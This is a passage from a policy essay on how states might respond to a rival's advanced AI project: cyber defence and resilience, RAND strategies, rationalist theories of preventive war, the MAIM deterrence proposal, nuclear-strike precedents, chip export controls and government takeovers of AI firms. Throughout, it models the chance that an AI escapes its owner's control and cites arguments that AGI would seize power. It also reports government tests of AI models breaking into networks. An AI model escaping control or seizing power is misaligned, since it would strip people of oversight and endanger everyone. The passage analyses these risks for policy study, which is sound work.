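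The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's Windows security features, and no security team was watching for intruders. A set-up error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was also small and had no cloud services. But AISI thinks that better software tools, a larger budget or human help could improve the models' results.

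Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

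Attackers have not won everywhere, and e may still be high against well-built systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models' ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

A defence that takes two years to build has to withstand the attacks that are possible by then, which may be much more capable than today's. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. If the faster pace continued for two years, models could handle tasks more than 30 times as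 long.

A defender has some advantages. It can search its own code with AI before an attacker sees it, and each flaw it fixes stays fixed. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Project DROMOS, in which the British government used a leading AI model to search its own code and found hundreds of possible flaws in a pilot. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* adds that most successful attacks in the NCSC's latest annual review exploited familiar weaknesses, and that the AI use the agency saw in real attacks did not enable any new class of attack. Basic measures, such as installing available fixes and protecting administrators' accounts, would therefore stop many of today's attacks. This evidence is less relevant to a future rival, which would have a stronger AI than any of the attackers in that review.

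Defenders may also need technology they don't have. Zelikow and colleagues expect that countermeasures against advanced AI will probably use advanced AI themselves, much as vaccine researchers work with the pathogens they want to stop. They propose that the United States and its allies organise this work together, with help from the leading companies. An outside party without access to advanced AI models may be unable to test its defences properly.

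The NCSC now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Folha de Pernambuco reported that governments and companies rushed to install security updates in late October 2026 after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites.

Updating this quickly has side effects. An update shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who installs it late is in more danger than before. Updates that go out within hours also get less testing, and a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Testing each update on a few machines first is a sensible compromise, but it takes some of the hours that the NCSC wants to save.

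According to the NCSC review, finding and patching flaws by hand won't be enough, and the long-term answer is technology that rules out whole types of flaw. Peterson and colleagues note that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. But the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software and hardware on insecure foundations, and nobody wants to start again. They suggest growing secure systems inside the old ones until the old ones become unnecessary, much as building codes require owners to strengthen a building against earthquakes whenever they renovate it. This gradual approach is cheaper than replacing everything, but slow.

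Public programmes are slow too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* lists £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence, and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across the economy. Attacks already cost the country far more than this. But Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

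The move to post-quantum cryptography has an even longer schedule. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum methods use other problems that should resist both. An AI that speeds up research could bring the danger forward, and attackers can copy encrypted messages now to read later. The NCSC, which restated its timetable in November 2026, asks organisations to identify by 2028 what they need to replace, move their most important systems by 2031, and finish by 2035. Anyone with secrets that must last for decades should move sooner and choose systems that can switch methods easily, because researchers or an AI may find weaknesses in the new methods too.

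### Resilience and RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so defence also includes resilience, the ability to keep essential services running and recover quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, somebody will eventually misuse a capable model even if developers align the leading models and keep them out of the wrong hands, so society has to be able to withstand that misuse.

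They also argue that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do, which would give society time to adapt. But the same slowness affects defence. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI assistant may take just as long to replace its insecure computers, and attackers can act in the meantime. Their case for resilience is therefore strongest if AI changes the world gradually. If one rival suddenly gains a decisive advantage, resilience may only reduce the loss.

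Two RAND strategies from 2026 apply similar ideas to the United States. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something close to pure defence. The country would become more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, so that it avoids disaster however the technology develops. It would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it.

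RAND's other strategy, Freedom of Action, is broader because it is meant to keep every response available. In a newsletter summary of the strategy, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains that RAND starts from five things nobody yet knows, each of which would change the best strategy (Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*).

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI about to become too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time, build defences and invest in resilience | The case for faster development is stronger |
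| Can people and AI systems coexist stably? | Building and using advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain or suppress development, or protect civilisation in other ways |
| Can countries cooperate to hold back? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one actor gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense for the United States, if it can stay ahead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
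| Can controls on technology suppress a project? | Deterrence becomes possible | Some can press on while others hold back |

RAND compares seven strategies. In three, the United States accepts advanced AI and dominates its development, develops it jointly with a group of countries that includes China, or prepares for it through voluntary commitments, testing and the capacity to recover from accidents. Another three aim to prevent advanced AI or survive it: a verified global halt, a halt at home backed by a readiness to destroy foreign projects, and, if everything else fails, scattered settlements that could survive a hostile AI. The seventh is to accelerate development and trust markets to make AI safe.

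Each strategy depends on answers that nobody has, so Freedom of Action postpones the choice and spends money on things that would help with several strategies. These include safety research, better knowledge of AI projects at home and abroad, tools to verify agreements, security agencies that can use AI, and emergency plans. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

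The strategy answers the objection to waiting, because it spends money to keep responses available. But it works only if the government commits to a response in time. A government can always find another reason to study the question, and if it never commits, it will have spent the money and be no safer than if it had ignored the project. RAND's advice also suits a superpower best. A small country can make emergency plans and watch the leading projects, but it cannot keep open an option to destroy them. For such a country, a shared defence of the kind Zelikow and colleagues propose may be the nearest equivalent.

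### When defence looks like preparation for attack

A rival may fear that a defence will also help its owner attack. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 nuclear missiles, and one builds a shield that can stop 50. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 960 of the other side's missiles, the shield can stop the remaining 40. The other country now has a reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis, even if the shield's owner never meant to attack. Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for situations like this, where one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other's reaction can leave both worse off.

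The United States and the Soviet Union took the problem seriously enough to limit missile defences by treaty in 1972, though the United States left the treaty in 2002. American work on missile defence has never led to war with Moscow, but this may be because no existing system could stop a large attack. The absence of war is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a defence worked.

Peterson and colleagues imagine a harder case, a worldwide defence against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, the precise control of matter at the scale of atoms. Engineers could design the defence well before anyone could build it, which would leave time for all countries to agree to switch it on together. But each country would also learn from the designs that whoever could build the system first could use it to attack. Even if nobody wanted a war, each might strike for fear that another would.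 Peterson and colleagues offer no simple answer to this problem.

AI defence can cause the same suspicion. An AI that finds flaws in its owner's code can also find them in the rival's, and an outsider cannot tell whether the owner is fixing the flaws or collecting them for an attack. A country whose networks are nearly impossible to attack could also launch a cyberattack with less fear of retaliation. If the rival speeds up its project in response, q rises. In the example where defence costs 1 and prevents half of L, an increase in q from 20% to just over 27% would cancel the benefit, even if r stayed the same.

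Most defences are less alarming than a missile shield. Backups, food reserves and spare electrical equipment are of little use in an attack, though a state that secretly stockpiled all of them during a crisis might still appear to be preparing to attack. Fearon's measures for protecting nuclear weapons, such as decoys, preserve a country's ability to retaliate without weakening the rival's. An outside party can also report the software flaws it finds to the makers, so that they fix them for everyone. This makes the rival's networks safer too, and the outside party gives up the chance to use those flaws itself.

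## Using force to stop or delay the project

Defence leaves the rival free to finish its AI and gives little protection if the AI then escapes. Force lowers q, the probability that the rival finishes, so it reduces the risks from both the rival and an escaped AI. But force can also start a war that leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. Political scientists have long tried to explain why governments fight when they could bargain.

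### Why rational parties fight

Two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on that result and save the lives and money. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If they split the stakes about 80 to 20, each side gets roughly what it could expect from fighting, without the losses of a war.

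In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why such deals can fail. One is that each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and may gain by hiding or exaggerating them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that their army could beat Japan's. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave his side a roughly 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese government would have accepted a compromise, but it could not convince the Russians that they were overconfident. They would have dismissed a boast, and proof might have revealed the plan of attack.

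The owner of an unreleased AI has the same difficulty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to cause more mistakes of this kind, because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its computers.

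Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the problem leads to war when power shifts far and fast enough. Suppose an outside party and its rival share a benefit worth 100 a year, such as a region's trade. The winner of a war would take the whole benefit, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. The rival needs one more year to finish a decisive AI.

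| | Before the AI is ready | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning a war | 40% | 90% |
| Rival's expected yearly gain from war | 32 | 72 |
| Outside party's expected yearly gain from war | 48 | 8 |
| Most the outside party can get from a peaceful deal | 68 | 28 |

Today, both sides would gain from splitting the benefit equally for ever, since 50 a year is more than either can expect from war. But once the rival has its AI, it can expect 72 a year from war and will no longer accept 50. The outside party would then get at most 28 a year, whereas attacking now would bring it 48 a year on average.

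The rival could try to prevent war by giving the outside party the whole benefit during the year it takes to finish the project. Over three years this would be enough, because the outside party would get 156 in total from waiting and 144 from war. Over four years it would get 184 from waiting and 192 from war, and the gap grows with each further year.

Let Δ be the rise in the rival's chance of winning and w the share of the benefit that war destroys. For parties that care about the distant future, war is better than waiting when

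**Δ(1 − w) > w.**

In the example Δ is 0.5 and w is 0.2, so the left side is 0.4 and the outside party attacks. If the AI raised the rival's chance of winning only from 40% to 60%, the left side would be 0.16 and the outside party would wait.

Since Δ cannot exceed 1, the condition never holds when war would destroy half or more of what the two sides are fighting over. In this model, two countries that expect a large nuclear exchange should never fight a preventive war, however powerful the AI. But the model leaves out the risk of losing control of the AI, so a government that expected its rival's AI to kill everyone might still attack. A government that believed it could keep the war small might also attack.

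Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, though it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

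A rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. In older European diplomacy, when a state gained territory, others expected it to allow them compensating gains, and sometimes it did. The owner of a leading AI project could similarly share its chips or give others access to its models. But concessions can also shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed. A rival may also fear that handing over its chips would expose it to further demands.

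Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI may one day help countries make binding commitments. That would remove the problem, but perhaps only after the period when preventive war is most tempting.

A side may also be tempted to strike first because striking second is worse. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to strike first. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, no truce is safe when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Two countries that could each disable the other's AI with a surprise cyberattack might be in this position.

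### When the rival can hide its work

The balance of power can shift because one state's economy outgrows its neighbour's, or because a state chooses to start a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, found that in the second case the danger of war depends on how well rivals can see the programme. If they can see it perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from starting, and there is peace. If the programme might go unnoticed, the state may try to finish it in secret and reveal its new power when it is too late to respond. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against a country that wasn't arming.

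Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme, but Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years. He had some reason to, because whatever they learned about his other weapons could have helped his enemies.

Inspecting an AI project raises a similar problem. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is doing nothing dangerous also learns where it is and how its owner protects it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage therefore wants more research on audits that can confirm one fact about an AI system without revealing others. Until such methods exist, a rival can reasonably refuse inspection even if its project is safe, so a refusal is only weak evidence of danger.

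### The payoff of force

Let k be the full cost of using force, including retaliation and any wider war, and let s now stand for the probability that force succeeds. Success lowers q to q′, and failure leaves it unchanged. The payoff of force is

**−k − [sq′ + (1 − s)q]H.**

Ignoring the project has a payoff of −qH, so force is better when

**s(q − q′)H > k.**

In the baseline example, q is 0.2 and H is 37. An attack with an even chance of halving q is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 37 = 1.85, so it is justified only if the outside party would lose less than that by attacking. An attack certain to end the project for good would be worth 0.2 × 37 = 7.4. The outside party's loss if the rival wins, L, is 30 on the same scale, so a war a quarter as bad as total defeat would do 7.5 of harm, more than even the certain attack is worth.

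Force is more attractive when the rival is likely to finish. If q is 0.7, ending the project for certain is worth 25.9. But by the time q is that high, the rival may have little left to do, and s may have fallen.

A successful attack seldom brings q′ to zero, because the rival can buy new chips, put up new buildings and start again. Its researchers still know how they trained the last model, and a copy of the model's weights fits on a few hard drives that could be anywhere. The rebuilt project will probably be harder to find. Another country may also finish first, and then the attack will only have changed who wins.

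Most attacks therefore only delay the project. A delay of two years lowers q only if somebody uses the time, for example to reach an agreement. It can also lower r if researchers get better at controlling AI, but the rival may do less of that research once it is hiding. Suppose that an attack halves q but makes the rival hide the project, which raises r from 0.1 to 0.4 and H from 37 to 58. The expected loss then falls by 1.6, from 7.4 to 5.8. It would have fallen by 3.7 if r had stayed at 0.1.

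A failed attack can leave the outside party worse off than not attacking. Suppose that failure makes the rival hurry as much as the hostile reaction did in the earlier example, which raised the expected loss to 13.2. If success halves q, and so lowers the expected loss to 3.7, an attack with an even chance of success has an average loss of (3.7 + 13.2) / 2 = 8.45, which is more than the 7.4 from ignoring the project. Even before counting any losses from the attack itself, attacking is a mistake unless its chance of success is above 61%.

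In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that an outside party that assumes the worst about AGI can easily persuade itself to use force. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence would work, and the only rational course would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with such power. Fearon thinks any useful discussion has to start by asking what AGI could not do.

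For a company or a private group, k also includes the risk of prosecution, because sabotage is a crime almost everywhere. A group that tried it would probably also discredit its own cause. Its lawful options are to sue the rival or to persuade a government to act.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A successful threat does far less damage than an attack. The 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a strategy based on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, no great power tries to gain dominance through AI, because each expects the others to sabotage any project that comes close. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to physical damage. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because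 the other would have retaliated.

MAIM resembles the earlier game in which the rival moves first and the outside party can respond in time. The rival gets 6 if it stops, 10 if it presses on and nobody attacks, and 2 if it presses on and somebody attacks. It therefore stops only if it thinks pressing on is more likely than not to lead to an attack.

The rival must also believe that it will be safe if it stops. Suppose it sees a 60% chance of attack if it presses on, which gives it an expected payoff of 5.2. It also sees a 20% chance of attack if it stops, because the outside party might misread what it is doing. An attack after stopping would leave it with 1, so its expected payoff from stopping is only 5, and it presses on. False alarms can therefore undermine deterrence even if the threat is believable.

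MAIM can work only if governments can see one another's projects, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has, but Brundage doubts that external signs alone can show whether those chips are doing civilian or military work. Those signs also cannot show how good the country's algorithms are. Under the MAIM proposal, states would let others see into their data centres, explain in advance how they would escalate, and build the centres far from cities, to make attacks more predictable and less deadly. These measures would help, but a state that planned to win the race would have good reason to refuse them.

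MAIM also needs a clear red line, an act that everybody knows will bring a response. According to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. An AI project has no such moment. An obvious candidate is the point at which AI does AI research without people, but companies automate that work gradually. METR's researchers needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI had sped up its research, and a foreign government would have to make the same judgement from outside, with a war at stake.

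*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), tests the proposal against a general theory of deterrence. Under this theory, the deterring side must communicate its red line clearly and commit credibly to penalizing anyone who crosses it. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, though the paper's title suggests changes could help.

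The RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat of force is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage would need less firepower, and recent progress in AI hacking has probably made it easier. But secret sabotage can slow a project only until the owner finds and repairs the damage, and the owner may not know who did it or what would make the saboteur stop.

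Nuclear weapons make the threat harder to believe. Fearon compares a war between countries without them to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. A government that thought it was about to lose its independence might accept a very high risk, but the project's owner might accept just as much to stop foreign bombers from attacking its territory.

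The damage also has to last. An attack on one data centre leaves the others running, and the sites Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the world's leading AI chips. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more, but a state that expected attacks would spread its chips out and hide them. If each attack delayed the project by only a few months, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly and risk a larger war each time.

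Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had raised several of these objections earlier, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They warned that each side would watch the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity and that misperceptions would multiply, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed cold because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither had a reason to strike first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be always ready to strike first.

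Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are comparing MAIM with a peaceful race that isn't possible, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

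The reply is strong if leaders expect one country to dominate, but there is little sign yet that they do. According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. Rendall and colleagues also see no evidence so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

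Much of the dispute is about how quickly power would shift. In Powell's model, war breaks out when power shifts by more than a certain amount in a single step. In the example above, a jump of 50 percentage points in one year caused a war. Spread over ten years, the same shift would be 5 points a year, well below the 25 points that would justify fighting, so the two sides could adjust their deal each year. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with no single moment that gives anyone total control. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear a shift closer to the sudden jump. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts make a jump more plausible than it was when either side wrote, though better AI research would still take time to become military power.

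Leaders' beliefs about AI progress may affect the risk of an attack as much as its actual speed. Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. According to Clark's newsletter, Import AI, their results suggest that the risk is highest when leaders believe AI will be very powerful. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make an attack more likely, but saying nothing leaves them unprepared.

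As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its own AI infrastructure hard to destroy. The last two measures would reduce what either side could gain by breaking the promise. The plan works best between two countries of similar strength, and offers little to a small state that cannot keep up.

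### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No government has published evidence of an attack meant to stop another country's AI project, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had fought the target before, if its foreign policy conflicted with their own, and if it was highly autocratic. All three factors have more to do with how harmful the target's success would be (L) than with how close it was to a bomb (q).

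Governments have often considered an attack and decided against it. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. It held back both times, and both countries later tested a bomb. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons now keep North Korea fairly safe from invasion, although its economy is tiny compared with America's. Advocates of early force want to avoid this sort of outcome. But neither bomb has led to the catastrophe they feared, and a war in 1994 might have killed a great many people in Seoul.

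The most disputed case is Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. It destroyed the reactor, Iraq never replaced it, and Saddam Hussein still had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait nine years later. Critics argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that foreign inspectors and technicians would have noticed an attempt. After the attack, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the nuclear program's staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though other Iraqi scientists have challenged his reliability.

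Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the case with newer Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Both camps are therefore partly right. The attack made each year of work less productive but made Iraq try much harder, so it could have raised or lowered q. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed finally ended the programme.

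That war also showed how much an attacker can miss. Just before the bombing, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than 20, according to a survey the US Air Force commissioned. Iraq had learned from Osirak to spread out its nuclear work and hide it.

Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria. Syria had outside help building it and never replaced it. An attack seems to work best against a single, conspicuous site that the owner cannot rebuild. A large AI data centre is conspicuous, but a wealthy country or company can have many and move work between them.

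The most recent test came in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, commanders and scientists, and the United States bombed three sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. President Trump declared the sites obliterated. In a preliminary assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated a delay of a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and enriching to that level is most of the work of reaching weapons grade. After the strikes, Iran restricted inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify where the uranium was.

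On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly because of its nuclear programme. They did so within nine months of the first attack, which fits the view that force mainly delays a programme. The second war also means that nobody can reliably measure how long the first attack alone would have delayed Iran. Damage to an AI programme would be even harder to assess, because its most important parts are files and knowledge.

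The 2026 war also damaged data centres. Amazon reported in March that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating against America's partners, and these were ordinary commercial data centres rather than AI laboratories. Customers lost services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions. The attacks suggest that cheap weapons can disable a data centre, but that the owner of a large network can continue elsewhere.

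### Export controls

Most coercion over AI so far has involved no violence. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. These restrictions count as force because they are partly meant to slow Chinese projects, which remain under Chinese control.

Controls on selling chips leave a gap, because a company can use chips it does not own. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases full of hard drives to other countries to get around the American rules. A company can also rent foreign chips over the internet. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this gap. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's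 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The effect of the new rule is still uncertain. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot would expect to wait a year or more between major models, about twice as long as now, if it lost all access to foreign chips. That would be a substantial delay, but companies that oppose a rule have reason to exaggerate its effects.

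The older controls haven't stopped China. Both models that came within four to seven months of closed ones on the British institute's hacking tests are Chinese. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can say by how much. The United States has also been inconsistent. In December 2025, for example, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A rival has less reason to change its plans in response to a restriction it expects the next government to lift.

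In the model, export controls can be better than a military strike even if they lower q by much less. Suppose a set of controls costs 0.3 in lost sales and enforcement and is certain to lower q from 20% to 18%. The controls are worthwhile because they reduce the expected loss by 0.02 × 37 = 0.74. An attack with an even chance of halving q would reduce the expected loss by 1.85, but the losses from a war would very probably be larger than that.

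Chip controls may have greater drawbacks over time. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would end America's leverage and make Chinese projects harder to track. China may also see them as the start of a campaign to keep it weak. If China concludes that it will lose access to chips whatever it does, it has no reason to hold back in return for keeping that access.

*Hedging for Better Bets*, a mathematical model of how declining powers deal with rising ones, suggests that mild pressure can sometimes calm a rivalry. The declining power doesn't know whether the rising one is hostile. If it trusts every friendly gesture, a hostile rival has good reason to fake one. Limited containment reduces what the rival can gain by pretending, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this is enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power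 is large. The result applies only if the outside party is unsure of the rival's aims. If it already knows that the two sides want incompatible things, a preventive war can still be rational.

Brundage would use coercion to enforce agreed rules. Countries would set safety and security standards for the most advanced AI projects, then sell the newest chips only to projects that accepted inspections. If a project broke the rules, they could stop exports or switch its chips off remotely. They could also add tariffs, financial restrictions or a full embargo, and in extreme cases a coalition could threaten military action. Countries would publish what triggers each step. Projects that complied would get benefits such as early access to commercial AI products.

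Brundage sees an important difference between this and a pre-emptive strike, because the threat applies only to a project that has violated a known standard. The rival can therefore avoid an attack by complying, which MAIM does not guarantee. But this approach still requires agreed standards and a way to detect violations. A government that could switch off another country's chips would also have great power over that country, so the other country would probably insist on making its own chips.

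## Taking over the project or the rival

After an attack, a rival can rebuild, and the outside party must then attack again or accept the result. Conquest avoids this because the rival no longer decides what to build. The new owner can shut the project down or finish the AI and keep it. But conquest usually takes more resources than an attack, and an owner that finishes the AI risks letting it escape.

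### The payoff of conquest

Let K be the full cost of conquest, including any war and the expense of keeping control afterwards. Let c be the probability that conquest succeeds, and G the value of holding control, compared as before with a world in which nobody builds the AI. If conquest fails, the rival carries on and the outside party still expects to lose qH. The payoff of conquest is therefore

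**−K + cG − (1 − c)qH.**

Ignoring the project has a payoff of −qH, so conquest is better when

**c(G + qH) > K.**

If the new owner shuts the project down for good, G is zero. In the baseline example, where qH is 7.4, a conquest that is certain to succeed is worth 7.4, the same as an attack that ends the project permanently. But few attacks do that. If each attack costs 1 and delays the project by two years, a ten-year delay costs 5, more than a takeover that costs 4.

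A new owner that finishes the AI may gain more. Suppose it has the same 20% chance of finishing as the rival had, gains 30 if the AI obeys it and loses 100 if the AI escapes. If the chance of escape is still 10%, G is 0.2 × (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100) = 3.4, and a certain conquest is worth 10.8. But G is negative if the chance of escape is above 23%, and at 40% it is −4.4. The takeover could make escape more likely, because the researchers who understand the system best may leave.

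In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that nobody could control such an AI, and that AGI would take power rather than grant it. If so, r is 1 for every owner, H is 100, and ignoring the project has a payoff of −20. For a conqueror that continues the work, G is also −20, so G + qH is zero and the conqueror loses K and gains nothing. A conqueror that shuts the project down avoids the loss of 20. Believing that AI is uncontrollable can therefore justify taking over a project to shut it down, but not to finish it.

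K and c depend mostly on whom the outside party is trying to control. A government may need only a new law to take over a company on its own territory, but it would have to go to war to subdue another state. Barring everyone else from building such an AI would require controlling what happens in every country for as long as anyone could build one.

### Taking over a company at home

A government commands the police and can change the law, so it can seize a company's buildings, chips and model weights fairly easily. If c is 0.9, a takeover in the example is worth up to 9.7.

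Keeping the staff is harder. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to run the company but could not use it. A government could make it harder for researchers to work elsewhere, but it could not easily make them do good research.

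A private buyer has even less power, because it usually needs the owners' consent. In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and the board refused.

The United States has not nationalised a leading AI company, but in February 2026 the Pentagon tried to dictate how Anthropic's models could be used. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or lose its contract. Anthropic would not let its Claude models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither, but should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose.

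A senior official threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs. In *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, the official told Copp and Duncan that the Pentagon could then use Anthropic's technology "regardless of if they want to or not". Invoking the law might have meant making Anthropic adapt its model to work without built-in safety limits. In AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the lawyer Joel Dodge said that no government had ever used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

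Anthropic did not give in, and the administration declared it a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to phase out its products. A court in California struck down one version of this designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a broader law, on September 25, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but it has not gained control of what the company builds.

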